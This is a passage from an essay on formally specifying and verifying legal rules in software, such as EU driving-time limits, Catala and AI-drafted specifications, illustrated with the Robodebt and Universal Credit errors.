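The firmest guarantee comes from leaving the model alone and proving the rule around it. Here a model `m` proposes a loan, and a lending rule sets a maximum, `cap`, for each applicant:

```
Definition capped (m : applicant -> nat) (a : applicant) : nat :=
  minn (m a) (cap a).

Theorem capped_ok : forall m a, capped m a <= cap a.
```

The function `minn` returns the smaller of two numbers. The proof takes one line, and `forall m` means the result holds for every model, including a badly trained one or next year's replacement. A benefit office could similarly prove that a fraud score alone never stops a payment and only sends the file to an official. These proofs don't show whether a loan below the cap is wise or whether the official reads the file.

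### Guarantees about harm

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification. The proof gives a quantitative guarantee, such as a bound on the probability of harm, that holds relative to the world model.

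Critics focus on that last condition. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that a proof is about symbols, and that a strong guarantee about the real world also requires an accurate enough model and good enough measurements to put into it. Dickson argues that nobody has either for the threats people care about most, such as those involving human biology. *Trustworthy AI* describes a milder version of the same problem for self-driving cars, where a proof of safety requires an accurate description of traffic, roads and pedestrians.

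The critics seem right about "harm" in general, at least for now. Their argument has less force against a narrow guarantee about a machine in a well-understood setting, and hardly any against `capped_ok`, which refers to nothing outside the computer. An authority that buys decision software should ask which kind of guarantee the supplier is offering. It is possible to prove that a program never pays out more than the statutory maximum, but proving that it never causes hardship would require a model of people's lives.

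### Five decisions

| Decision | Facts as numbers or categories? | Complete, without discretion? | What one can specify |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving hours | Yes, from the tachograph | Nearly | Whether a week exceeds the limits |
| Tax due | Mostly | Usually, once someone has classified the items | The amount |
| Disability assessment | Partly | No | The award that follows from an assessor's findings |
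| Credit score | Inputs yes, "correct" no | There is no rule to complete | Monotonicity, robustness, hard limits |
| Parole | Partly | No | Eligibility dates and required steps |

The rules on driving hours are the best suited to specification, though an official must still apply Article 12, and somebody must resolve the ambiguities in Article 6(1) before it can be specified. Tax is similar on a larger scale. The calculation is arithmetic, but a person may have to decide whether a dinner was a business expense.

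In a disability assessment, an assessor must judge how far a claimant can walk on an ordinary day and how much help she needs, and two assessors may well disagree. The program can calculate the award from the assessor's findings. It can also withhold a decision until the assessor has made a finding under every heading the law requires, which is the kind of structural check that Heydari and Leowald propose for open-textured law. This check ensures that no heading is forgotten, but the assessor can still make a careless finding.

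A credit score has no rule behind it, so the lender has to settle for the narrower properties and test accuracy by statistics.

Parole decisions combine discretion with prediction. Hildebrandt describes COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use when they decide on parole or detention. Its makers started with 137 possible factors and kept the seven that correlated most strongly with reoffending. The judge remains responsible for the decision, but Hildebrandt fears that the software's apparent objectivity will sway it. Proving that COMPAS computes its formula correctly would be possible, but might make this worse by lending mathematical authority to a score that nobody has shown to be right for the prisoner in question.

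## Writing the specification from a legal rule

Anyone who programs Article 6(1) must make several decisions that the legislator left open, even though the article has no vague words like "reasonable" and the Regulation defines its main terms. Most of these decisions are trivial, but one determines whether certain drivers pay a fine.

### Days, weeks and seconds

Daily driving time runs from one rest period to the next and does not reset at midnight. Suppose a driver sets off at 18.00 on Monday and drives until 22.30, takes a 45-minute break, drives from 23.15 to 03.45, takes another 45-minute break, and drives from 04.30 to 05.30. He has driven ten hours and used one of his two extensions. A program that adds up driving by calendar day would count 5 hours 15 minutes on Monday and 4 hours 45 minutes on Tuesday, and miss the extension.

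The definition also omits driving between two weekly rest periods, as Joosten and García Montoya (2024) noticed in *Le Nozze di Giustizia*. On a literal reading, someone who works a single day between two weekly rests could drive for 13.5 hours, in three stints of four and a half hours separated by the compulsory breaks, and have no daily driving time. This assumes that a daily rest extended into a weekly one no longer counts as a daily rest. New drivers fall into a similar gap, because their cards show no earlier rest period from which to start counting. A court would probably reject both results, but someone still has to write an instruction for each case into the program.

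In the European Union's Regulation, a week always starts on Monday at 00.00, although a recital adds that drivers may start their own working week on any day. A regular "weekly" rest period, however, is any rest of at least 45 hours, whenever it falls.

Leap seconds occasionally add a second to coordinated universal time (UTC), and could remove one, to keep it in step with the Earth's rotation. Guintchev and colleagues worry that if a Sunday lost its last second, "24.00 on Sunday" would not exist, and a program that applied the rule literally might extend the week by another seven days. They concede in a footnote that 24.00 is by convention another name for 00.00 on the next day, which seems to resolve the problem.

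Which clock the tachograph uses matters more. The law prescribes UTC, but Joosten and García Montoya report that tachographs keep Unix time, which ignores leap seconds, and they put the difference at 27 seconds. Minutes therefore begin at different moments on the two clocks. A lorry in a queue might move for 32 seconds, stand for 28, and repeat this for hours. If each minute begins as the lorry moves off, the longest unbroken activity in every minute is driving, so every minute counts as driving. On a clock whose minutes begin 27 seconds later, each minute contains 5 seconds of driving, 28 of standing and 27 of driving, so the stop is longest and no minute counts as driving. Joosten and García Montoya describe a five-hour pattern that is all driving on one clock and all rest on the other. They call it artificial, but cite a difference of about 8 per cent in real records.

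### The Sunday night shift

Guintchev and colleagues think the most serious problem is a shift that begins on Sunday evening and ends on Monday morning. A driver who drives for more than nine hours in that shift uses up an extension, but the Regulation does not settle which week the extension belongs to.

Suppose a driver takes his weekly rest midweek and often works on Sunday nights. The table counts his long shifts, those with more than nine and at most ten hours of driving. No long shift runs into week 1 from the week before.

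| Week | Long shifts inside the week | Long shifts from Sunday into the next Monday |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |

If a Sunday shift counts in the week in which it begins, week 1 has three long shifts and the driver has broken the law. He has not broken it if the shift counts in the week in which it ends, because every week then has exactly two long shifts.

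A more generous reading lets each Sunday shift count in either week, as long as it counts only once. The driver is innocent on this reading too, because he can count every Sunday shift in the later week. But suppose he drives one more long shift inside week 4. He now has nine long shifts in four weeks, when only eight are allowed, so no allocation makes all four weeks legal. Depending on the allocation, any of the four can be over the limit. For example, only week 1 is illegal if all three Sunday shifts count in the week they begin, and only week 4 is illegal if they all count in the later week.

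On the generous reading, nobody can give a final verdict on week 1 until week 4 is over. The chain can be much longer, since each additional week with one long shift inside it and another on Sunday night extends it. A driver card has to hold only 56 days of records, so a nine-week chain can begin before the oldest record on the card.

To state this generally, let a_i be the number of long shifts inside week i. Let s_i be 1 if a long shift runs from week i into the next week, and 0 if not. Let x_i be 1 if that shift counts in week i, and 0 if it counts in the next. Week i complies when

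```
a_i + s_i * x_i + s_(i-1) * (1 - x_(i-1)) <= 2
```

Setting every x to 1 gives the reading by beginning, and setting them all to 0 gives the reading by end. On the generous reading, the record is legal if a single choice of x values satisfies the inequality in every week. An inspector can't judge neighbouring weeks separately because they share an x.

These differences exist in real software. Müller and Joosten (2023), in *Model-checking in the Foundations of Algorithmic Law*, count the shift in the week that starts on the Monday, but they report that tachograph readers vary. One program, Police Controller, lets the user fix the choice or pick the allocation that minimises the fine. In a drivers' forum thread, *Sunday N/Shift and Fixed Working Week / 10hr Drive*, an anonymous contributor defends another reading, that the extension belongs to the week in which the driver passes his ninth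 hour. The post has no legal weight, but the reading is sensible and a programmer could easily have adopted it.

A lawyer could reasonably support the generous reading with Article 8(9), which lets a weekly rest period that falls in two weeks count in either week, but not in both. She could argue that the same should hold for driving. Her opponent could reply, just as reasonably, that the legislator knew how to grant such a choice and granted it only for rest.

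Jespersen and colleagues found that Article 8(9) itself produces chains like the one above. A driver who starts a weekly rest at midday on Sunday and ends it the following Saturday needs to count that rest toward the first week. He is then fined for not resting in the second week, though he rested for nearly all of it. If he starts another such rest the next day, the second week becomes legal and the violation moves to the third.

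### Where the choice goes in the formal text

In Gallina, one can number the minutes from a Monday at 00.00, so that each week has 10,080 of them. Two possible definitions of the week to which a shift belongs are:

```
Definition week_by_start (s : shift) : nat := begins s %/ 10080.
Definition week_by_end (s : shift) : nat := ends s %/ 10080.
```

The symbol `%/` divides and drops the remainder, and `begins` and `ends` give the numbers of the shift's first and last driving minutes. A shift from 18.00 on Sunday to 05.30 on Monday runs from minute 9,720 to minute 10,409. The first definition puts the shift in week 0 and the second in week 1.

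Both definitions are precise, and Rocq accepts either. The writer must choose one to state the rule in a formal language, but the language gives her no reason to prefer either.

The choice can also be made outside the function, where nobody looks. `article6_1_min`, the function from the first section, takes a list of driving totals already divided into weeks. The theorem `check_correct` is true however that division treats Sunday night. Guintchev and colleagues write that their function leaves no room for underspecification or ambiguity, because everything in it is explicit there or elsewhere. That holds for the function's computation, but the dispute over Sunday night is about its input. An auditor therefore has to trace the tachograph record back to the code that divides it into weeks.

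### Who may choose

Jespersen and colleagues complain that programmers, not legislators, now decide what is legally correct. Guintchev and colleagues ask who should be entitled to choose the rule's meaning, how they should choose it, and how the public should be told. In their case study, they found no legal procedures for settling these questions before an authority outsources the work. Police forces and other authorities across Europe buy different private programs to check drivers' records. Since these programs treat Sunday night differently, whether the driver in the table is found guilty could depend on the checkpoint.

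The legislator could end the dispute by adding one sentence to Article 6(1). Jespersen and colleagues also discuss a more radical solution, making the algorithm itself the law. One advantage is that this would remove discrepancies between translations. In English, Article 8(2) requires that a driver "shall have taken" a new daily rest within 24 hours, which literally means that he has finished it. The Portuguese version requires only that he take it. But a programmer's mistake would then become law too, and a court would have no independent text by which to judge it a mistake.

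An executive body can act faster. A recital in the Regulation calls for efforts to ensure uniform interpretation by national authorities, and the European Commission's *Guidance notes on the implementation of Community rules on driving times* come out of discussions among the Member States. The Commission also publishes questions and answers for drivers, operators and enforcers. Interpretation and enforcement have still diverged, and a recital drafted for a later amendment, reproduced by EUmonitor, attributes this to unclear rules on weekly rest and other matters. Published guidance lets drivers know a ministry's reading in advance, but it doesn't bind a court, so that reading may still fail on appeal.

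A contractor is often the first person who has to choose an interpretation of the law, but has no authority to settle it. Guintchev and colleagues warn that an unexplained choice can make the resulting decisions arbitrary and the responsible authority liable. They also warn that a private developer's conflicts of interest may go unnoticed. For example, a firm that sells the same program to hauliers and to the police has customers who want opposite interpretations.

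The contractor should therefore draft the possible readings and leave the choice to the authority. A useful record of each choice would contain the readings, a case where they give different verdicts, the reason for the decision and the name of the official who made it. For Sunday night, the table above could be that case. An official who has never seen Gallina can understand that week 1 has three long shifts on one reading and two on the other.

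### Choosing a formal language

Rocq's logic is general enough to state the generous reading almost as a lawyer would: some allocation of the Sunday shifts leaves every week with at most two long shifts. Checking this literally, by trying every allocation, would take far too long. A year of 52 weeks has 51 boundaries between weeks, so there could be 2⁵¹ allocations, more than two million billion.

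A faster program goes through the weeks once. It counts each Sunday shift in the earlier week if there is room, and in the next week otherwise. If a week still has more than two long shifts, the record is illegal. This gives the right answer because using spare room in an earlier week never adds long shifts to a later week. A Rocq user can keep the slow statement as the specification for the lawyer to read, run the fast program, and prove that the two agree.

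The drawback of a general logic is that people can write rules for which no fast program exists and get no warning. Joosten and García Montoya imagine a law that divides a divorcing couple's goods so that the two shares are as close as possible in value. They conclude that a supervisor could never check the result for 1,000 items, because there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible divisions. But if the goods are worth a million euros in all and each has a price in whole euros, a program can go through the items one by one and keep a table of the totals it can reach, which takes about a billion steps. Whether a rule is practical can depend on details such as whether prices are in whole euros, and whoever writes the specification may need a computer scientist to point this out.

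Müller and Joosten instead want a single checking program that takes any law from a large family, along with any driver's record, and decides whether the record complies. Authorities would then not have to build and validate a new program after every reform. The language for writing the laws has to be weak enough for the checker to finish in reasonable time, yet able to express real regulations in a form people can read.

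A record can be treated as a string of letters, one for each minute of driving, rest or other work, so two months make 87,840 letters. One candidate for writing the specification is monadic second-order logic, which can describe whole sets of minutes and expresses the Regulation naturally, but the checking time grows explosively with the length of the law. Linear temporal logic, which engineers commonly use to verify systems, has operators such as "in the next minute" but can't keep a running total. A straightforward way to express the 56-hour weekly limit in this logic is to list the permitted patterns of driving minutes one by one, which takes more than 10²⁷⁸⁴ clauses.

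Müller and Joosten settle on stopwatch automata. An automaton of this kind moves between a few states, such as driving, break and daily rest, and has stopwatches that run in some states and stand still in others. For Article 6(1), one stopwatch runs while the driver drives. When he starts a daily rest, there are three possibilities:

- If the stopwatch shows nine hours or less, the automaton simply moves on.
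- If it shows more than nine and at most ten, a counter goes up by one.
- If it shows more than ten, there is no permitted move and the automaton rejects the record.

A counter above two also blocks the way out of the daily rest, and the change of week sets the counter back to zero.

The counter goes up only when the rest begins, so a long shift that ends on Monday morning counts in the new week. Müller and Joosten mention this choice in a remark, but someone who saw only the automaton would have to work it out from the order in which the counter rises and resets. Their printed construction also lacks a step that returns the driving stopwatch to zero after a rest, so the automaton, taken literally, would add Tuesday's driving to Monday's. The intention is clear and the repair is easy, but the error is a good reason to have a machine check even an expert's formalisation.

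They prove an upper limit on the checking time that grows only in proportion to the length of the record but also contains the factor tᶜ, where t is the largest stopwatch limit and c is the number of stopwatches, including counters. The stopwatch for the week goes up to 10,081 minutes, so ten stopwatches make this factor greater than 10⁴⁰, and the Regulation needs more than ten. Actual checks may be far faster than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. Because the language is weaker, similar algorithms can also check whether a law permits any behaviour at all, or plan a driver's next week with as much legal driving as possible.

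### Catala

Catala, the language for legislation from the previous section, stays closest to the statute. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), in *Catala*, designed it so that each legal paragraph has its own piece of code. A lawyer and a programmer can go through the statute together, one paragraph at a time, and when the legislator amends a paragraph they know which code to change. Rules and exceptions keep their order as well. In the notation that Heydari and Leowald use for Catala's core, the daily limit in minutes could be

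```
( ( | extended := 600 ) | true := 540 )
```

This means the limit is 540 minutes, or 600 on an extended day. The nine-hour limit comes first and the exception second, as in Article 6(1). A separate rule still has to limit extended days to two a week, and somebody still has to decide which week an extended day counts toward if it runs past midnight on Sunday.

Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko formalised Catala's compilation scheme in F*, a programming language with built-in support for proofs, and proved it correct. The scheme translates rules with exceptions into a small, generic language, which other translators can turn into ordinary code. Their theorem is about the scheme, so a user must still trust the software that implements it and the later translation into a language such as Python or Java.

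Catala's developers have built a detector for one kind of hidden choice, the rounding of dates. One month after 31 January could be the last day of February or 1 March, and a statute may not specify which. A claimant who has one month from 31 January and applies on 1 March is late on the first reading and on time on the second. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (Monat, Fromherz and Merigoux, 2024) describes how the Catala compiler extracts date calculations and passes them to Mopsa, an analysis tool that tries to prove or disprove that the rounding makes no difference. Where the law specifies the rounding, the programmer can set it for that part of the code.

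An authority could treat Sunday night similarly. Its program would apply both readings to each record, issue a decision automatically if the results agree, and send the record to an official if they don't. Week B from the first section has no Sunday shift, so it would be decided automatically. The law would still be ambiguous, but a programmer could no longer choose a reading unnoticed, and the number of records sent to the official would show how urgently the law needs amending.

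Heydari and Leowald report that work with Catala helped uncover a bug in the official program of France's family benefits fund. They say the program departed from the legislature's intention on fine distinctions that became visible only through formalisation. A 2023 study of French housing benefits by Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani refers in its subtitle to "unnoticed programming choices".

### Translation by AI

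A language model can draft a specification much faster than a lawyer and a programmer can. Heydari and Leowald propose that a model translate statutes into an extension of Catala with operators for obligation, permission, prohibition and time. A verifier would then check the result and send any errors back to the model for another attempt. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) translates traffic rules into Prolog, an older logic programming language. Legal material has also started to appear in general proof assistants, as in the 2026 work on patent analysis in Lean.

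Heydari and Leowald cite an experiment by Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger in which GPT-4.1 translated French tax law into Catala, and 88.8 per cent of the code was syntactically valid. Newer models probably do better, but this figure measures only syntax, and syntactically valid code can still calculate the wrong tax.

Heydari and Leowald's verifier can detect a duration where a date belongs, an input with no defined result, or two exceptions that conflict, but it has no access to what the legislator meant. It would pass both `week_by_start` and `week_by_end`. It would also pass a specification that limits extensions to three a week, unless somebody had separately supplied the correct limit of two. Their claim that the verifier establishes whether the translation is correct therefore seems too strong.

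Work outside law has reportedly reached 99 per cent soundness by having models formalise the same text several times and comparing the results by symbolic reasoning. For statutes, the disagreements may be more valuable than the agreements. If one draft puts Sunday night in the old week and another puts it in the new, the law is ambiguous and a person should settle it. If all the drafts agree, the law may be clear, or the models may share a tendency to read it the same way.

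In *Natural Language Specifications in Proof Assistants*, Gordon and Matskevich (2022) reject learned translation for this purpose. They object that a model leaves no reliable evidence of why it translated a sentence as it did, and that nobody can precisely correct the meaning it assigns to a single word. Human translators often leave no checkable record either, apart from informal comments. Gordon and Matskevich's prototype, built inside Rocq, translates English using explicit grammar rules and a dictionary. For the sentence "four is even", the dictionary defines "four" as the number 4 and "is even" as a function that takes a number and returns the claim that it is even. A grammar rule applies this function to 4, which produces the claim that 4 is even.

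With such a system, an auditor could look up "week" in the dictionary and see what its author had decided. But the prototype handles only a very small fragment of mathematical English, and Article 6(1) is far beyond it. For now, it looks more practical to have a lawyer and a programmer correct an AI draft line by line, provided they write down the choices they find.

### A rule that few people can read

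Guintchev and colleagues consider unreadability the main drawback of writing law in a formal language. Most citizens can't read Gallina, and neither can most of the officials who would have to apply it. Even the two lines for Article 6(1) require some training in mathematical notation, and a reader also has to find the definitions behind them. The driver in week B would need to know what the list `w` contains before he could dispute the result. There may be too much underlying data for anyone to go through by hand before the legal deadline for an objection. Guintchev and colleagues add that existing legal institutions are largely unprepared for formal law, and that it isn't clear whether the legislature or the executive should issue it.

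In favor of formal language, they cite uniform results and the possibility of proof, and they suggest that public certification could help people who will never read the proof. They don't recommend either language. Ordinary language also has less of an advantage here than it seems, since a driver who reads Article 6(1) will probably misunderstand "daily" without realizing it.

An authority can publish the legal text and the specification side by side, with worked cases, such as the four weeks above, that readers of either can follow. It then has to state which prevails if they differ. Unless a legislature has enacted the specification, the legal text must prevail. A driver who can show that the specification misreads Article 6(1) should win his appeal, even if the program followed the specification perfectly.

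## Testing whether the specification says what was meant

It is better to find a misreading of Article 6(1) before a driver has to appeal, but the proof won't reveal one. The theorem `check_correct` equates two Gallina expressions, `check 0 w` and `legal w`, without comparing either to what the legislator meant. Writing that intention down in Gallina to compare it with `legal` wouldn't solve the problem, because it would only produce a second specification, which might also differ from what the legislator meant.

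This is why a verified program is only as good as its specification, and why people have to test the specification by other means.

### A program that always returns an empty list

Newcomers to verification often specify a sorting program by requiring only that its output be in ascending order, according to Goldweber, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IronSpec*. In Gallina this could be:

```
Definition sorts (f : list nat -> list nat) : Prop :=
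  forall w, sorted leq (f w).
```

`Prop` is the type of statements that someone can prove, and `sorted leq` tests whether each number is at most the next. A program that always returns the empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. The kernel will correctly accept a proof that the program meets it. Adding a requirement that the output contain the same numbers as the input, each equally often, fixes the specification.

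A benefit rule can have the same fault. Suppose people with an income of up to 1,500 euros are entitled to a benefit, and the specification is:

```
Definition benefit_spec (decide : nat -> bool) : Prop :=
  forall income, decide income -> income <= 1500.
```

This requires that anyone who receives the benefit has an income of at most 1,500 euros. A program that refuses everybody meets it. So does a more plausible program whose author typed 1400 instead of 1500, which wrongly refuses people with incomes above 1,400 and up to 1,500 euros. The specification should have been `decide income = (income <= 1500)`, which requires the program to grant the benefit to everyone with an income of at most 1,500 euros and refuse everyone else.

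Experts also make specification errors. Goldweber and colleagues found ten in six verified open-source systems. The specification of the file server daisy-nfsd allowed a program that always returns an error. In an encryption library from Amazon Web Services, a program could return a single zero byte as the encrypted text, whatever the input, and still meet the specification. The library's code seemed correct, but the proof would not have caught an update that broke it in this way.

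A specification that is too strong forbids correct behaviour. People usually notice this sooner than when a specification is too weak, because they cannot complete the proof for a correct program. Researchers call the two faults unsoundness and incompleteness but disagree about which is which, so "too weak" and "too strong" are clearer terms.

`legal` can't be too weak in this way, because it gives exactly one answer for every list, though that answer can still be wrong. The format test in `article6_1_min` is a further weakness. If `is_weeklyDP` accidentally required eight daily totals, hardly any real week would pass the test, and `article6_1_min` would return true for almost every driver. One record that passes the format test and yields false, such as week B, rules out the extreme case in which nobody can ever break the rule.

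### Running decided cases

The cheapest check is to take cases that officials or courts have already decided and see whether the specification gives the same answers. Rocq can evaluate `legal` directly:

```
Compute legal [:: 550; 545; 500; 541; 430].
```

This is week B, and Rocq prints `false`. If the author had mistakenly allowed three long days, it would print `true`. Week A contains a day of exactly 540 minutes, so it would reveal the mistake of writing `540 <= d`. But neither week would reveal a missing ten-hour limit, because neither has a day above 600 minutes.

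The test set also needs wrong decisions, which the specification should reject. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* (Feng, 2026) describes how to produce them automatically. A program changes a correct output slightly, for example by adding 1 to a number or inserting an element in a list, and tests whether the specification still accepts it. If the correct fine is 60 euros, the program would try 59 and 61. This method showed that 13 of 188 specifications in one published collection and 18 of 104 in another were too weak, although they had been vetted as reference examples.

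Some specifications can't simply be run, such as the generous reading of the Sunday night shift, which requires that some allocation of shifts make every week legal. For these, Goldweber and colleagues write a small proof about each concrete example. Their 70 proofs for deliberately faulty specifications exposed every fault, and a person had to help with only 21, adding 1.7 lines on average. When such a proof fails, the specification may be wrong, or the prover may have missed a proof that exists. The tester should then try to prove the opposite. If that succeeds, the specification conflicts with what the tester expected.

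Goldweber and colleagues used this method to find three errors that had hidden one another in the specification of QBFT, a protocol that lets computers agree on the next block of a blockchain even if some of them cheat. The specification's model of cheating computers wrongly prevented them from forwarding certain signatures. When the researchers removed that restriction, the safety proof failed, because two other errors had given the cheating computers powers they shouldn't have had.

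Decided cases can only test situations that have arisen, and officials may have decided some of them wrongly. If an office has always added up driving by calendar day, a correct specification will disagree with its files. The choice of cases also matters. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, tested specifications on problems from a programming competition, including inputs that competitors had designed to break each other's programs. These inputs exposed errors that the official tests missed. An authority's nearest equivalent is probably its appeal files, where somebody had a reason to look for cases that the rule handles badly.

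### Proving what experts expect

Someone who knows the trade can often name consequences that any correct version of the rule must have. A haulier might say that less driving should never turn a legal week into an illegal one:

```
Theorem less_driving : forall v w,
  all2 leq v w -> legal w -> legal v.
```

The condition `all2 leq v w` means that the two weeks have the same number of days and that each day in `v` is at most as long as the same day in `w`. The theorem is true because shortening a day can't push it over 600 minutes or make it a long day.

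The same statement about `article6_1_min` can be false. Suppose the format test rejects any daily total above 1,440 minutes. A week with one day of 1,500 minutes fails the test, so the function returns true. If that day drops to 700 minutes, the week passes the test and the function returns false. Attempting the proof shows that the function treats damaged records as compliant, which weeks A and B would never reveal.

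But `less_driving` stays true if the author allows three long days, forgets the ten-hour limit, or declares every week legal. Proving a consequence rules out only the errors that would make it false.

Experts can also be wrong about what to expect. Suppose a driver has two long shifts inside week 1 and a third that ends at 00.05 on Monday, after 590 minutes of driving. If a shift counts in the week in which it ends, week 1 is legal. If he had stopped ten minutes earlier, at 23.55 on Sunday, the shift would still have been long but would have counted in week 1, so he would have broken the law by driving less. If a shift counts in the week in which it begins, the same can happen to a driver who starts ten minutes later. The generous reading doesn't help, because a shift that no longer crosses midnight can count in only one week. The haulier's expectation therefore holds for a fixed list of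 daily totals but fails for the full record on all three readings. A lawyer has to decide whether to accept that, and it may be a reason to ask for an amendment.

Arm, which designs processors, has used this kind of check on a large scale. *How Can You Trust Formally Verified Software?* (Reid, 2017) describes the company's 15,000-line specification for small processors, which it tests with 3,500 programs that run more than 250 million instructions. The manual also contained English sentences about what must never happen. One lists four events that can end a state called lockup, and implies that nothing else can. Reid turned such sentences into logical statements and had a solver look for violations. By 2017, this had exposed 12 errors in the specification. Reid explains that tests alone aren't enough because if someone adds an instruction to the specification and forgets its security check,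 the existing tests are unlikely to catch the omission, since nobody wrote them with the new instruction in mind.

### Breaking the program on purpose

A tester can also introduce an error into a correct program and see whether the proof still goes through. If it does, the specification is too weak to exclude that error. Take this specification for the tachograph program:

```
forall w, check 0 w -> all (fun d => d <= 600) w
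```

The statement requires that any week the program passes has no day over 600 minutes. If the tester changes `k < 2` in the program to `k < 5`, a driver can have five long days, but the statement remains provable because whoever wrote it forgot the rule about long days. With `legal` as the specification, the proof would fail, and week B would be a counterexample.

Goldweber and colleagues instead leave the program alone and make small changes to the specification, such as replacing "at most" with "less than". They discard any change that makes the specification weaker or trivially true, and rerun the whole proof. If the proof still passes, the program satisfies a stricter specification than the original, and a person has to decide whether the original was too loose. For example, with the program that always returns an empty list, the proof still passes after "each number is at most the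 next" is changed to "each number is less than the next". That should puzzle the author, since a program that sorts lists with repeated numbers can't satisfy the stricter version.

Goldweber and colleagues found that 61 such changes survived across all the specifications they tested, and judged 13 of them to be false alarms. A run took between 80 and 191 minutes on a cluster of 21 servers for the largest systems, so the people who had to interpret the results probably cost more than the computing.

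This check measures only whether the specification is looser than the program. If both contain the same mistake, such as `540 <= d`, they agree and no warning appears. For a specification like `legal`, which fixes every answer, breaking the program reveals almost nothing about whether those answers are right.

### Two teams

Two teams can formalise the same legal text independently and then try to prove that their specifications are equal. The proof succeeds if one team writes `d <= 600` and the other `d < 601`, because the two agree on whole numbers. It fails if one team counts the Sunday night shift in the week it begins and the other in the week it ends, and the driver with three long shifts in week 1 is a counterexample. The comparison can therefore reveal an ambiguity in the law that neither team had noticed.

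The two teams can still make the same mistake, especially if they rely on the same guidance or ask the same official. The method also costs twice as much, and proving that two complicated specifications are equal may be very hard. A cheaper alternative is to run both specifications on many records and examine the records on which they disagree.

Reid similarly recommends giving one specification several uses. Arm uses its specification both to simulate processors and to verify their designs, so one engineer may find an error that another has missed. If the police, hauliers' planning software and driving instructors all used the same specification of Article 6(1), somebody would soon notice a wrong limit.

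### Letting officials read the definitions

Readers can notice what no one thought to test, such as a missing exception for drivers looking for a safe place to stop, but even careful readers miss a lot. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes an AI-written specification for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. The specification required every element of the result to occur in both lists and none to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", yet the empty list satisfies it, as it does the faulty sorting specification. Automated tests found this error and several others that the reviewers had missed.

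Some errors are nearly invisible to anyone who doesn't know the language. On the type `nat`, subtraction stops at zero, so 600 − 700 is 0. An official who reads `0 <= 600 - d` will think it forbids more than 600 minutes of driving, but it is true for every `d`. Feng reports such an error in one of the published collections, where truncated subtraction made a specification accept a slash in place of the digit 0.

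Showing officials cases may work better than showing them definitions. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a tool that generates several candidate programs from a request, looks for inputs that give different outputs, and has the user choose the right one. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written programs that they judged correctly rose from 40 to 84 per cent. The study was small and used short programming exercises, but an official doesn't need to read Gallina to say whether the driver in week 1 should pay a fine.

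### When AI writes the specification

AI systems now write many specifications, and researchers have begun to measure how often these are right. Agarwal and colleagues gave AI agents 581 programming problems and asked for specifications in Verus, a verification tool for the language Rust. They tested each specification on correct and incorrect examples. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 77.8 per cent right, other leading models between 51.1 and 57.8 per cent, and open-source models about a quarter or less. The faulty specifications omitted an assumption about the input, accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones. Agents often failed to write a correct specification for a problem even when they could write a correct program for it.

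*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower scores on 164 problems in Rocq, from 1 per cent for the worst model to 28 per cent for the best. The best model's low score mostly reflects the difficulty of the proofs, because a specification succeeded only if an AI system could also prove that it accepted every correct example. When Yang and colleagues applied the same test to specifications written by human experts, the best AI prover completed the proof for only 50 of the 164, not far above the best model's 46 successes.

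Success rates were also low for *TLA+*, a language for describing how systems change over time. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested 25 open-weight models on 26 specifications, using four prompting methods. Only one method produced specifications that passed an automatic checker, in 56 of 650 attempts. Some failures had mundane causes, such as a missing module, so this result is also a poor measure of whether the models understood what they were asked to specify.

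*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) covers 1,403 C programs. The models received a program and, in some runs, a description of what it should do. When the program was correct, adding the description did not raise the share of specifications that passed verification. One explanation is that the models mainly describe the code they are given. If so, a model given both Article 6(1) and a faulty program may copy the fault into the specification, and the proof will then succeed. An authority should have the model draft the specification from the legal text alone, before giving it a program.

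Having a second AI system review the result helps only partly. Agarwal and colleagues found that an AI judge missed 26 per cent of the errors their tests caught.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government demanded repayment of benefits under a scheme known as Robodebt. The *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) describes how the scheme compared tax office records of people's annual income with the income they had declared to the benefits agency every fortnight. If the two didn't match and the person supplied no further evidence, the scheme spread the annual income evenly over the fortnights. But the law based the benefit on what the person had earned in each fortnight.

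Suppose, using invented rates, that a benefit pays 600 dollars a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar above 100 earned in that fortnight. A casual worker earns 2,000 dollars in each of 13 fortnights and claims nothing. In the other 13 she has no work and claims the full 600. She owes nothing. The program averages her earnings over all 26 fortnights, which gives 1,000 dollars a fortnight and would entitle her to only 150. It therefore calculates that she owes 450 dollars for each of the 13 fortnights in which she claimed, or 5,850 dollars in all.

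A proof of correctness would have shown that the program calculated this debt exactly as specified, for every possible income. The division by 26 was correct arithmetic, but the debts were unlawful. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put them at more than 1.7 billion Australian dollars, against about 433,000 people.

Several checks could have exposed the error. Recalculating a debt from a file with a full set of payslips would have given a different amount. A specification written from the statute would have taken a list of fortnightly incomes, and Rocq would have rejected a single annual figure. Someone would then have had to write a function that turns one annual figure into 26 fortnightly ones, and a lawyer could have asked what entitled them to do so. But the Commission found that government lawyers had already warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation,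 and a check is useful only if someone with the power to stop the program acts on it.

### Two paydays in one month

The amount of Universal Credit, a British benefit for people on low incomes, depends on the wages a claimant receives in each monthly assessment period. Four single mothers received their wages around the end of the month, close to the date their assessment periods changed. When payday fell on a weekend or a bank holiday, the employer paid early, and the program counted two months' wages in one period and none in the next. Their case reached the Court of Appeal as *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson* (2020).

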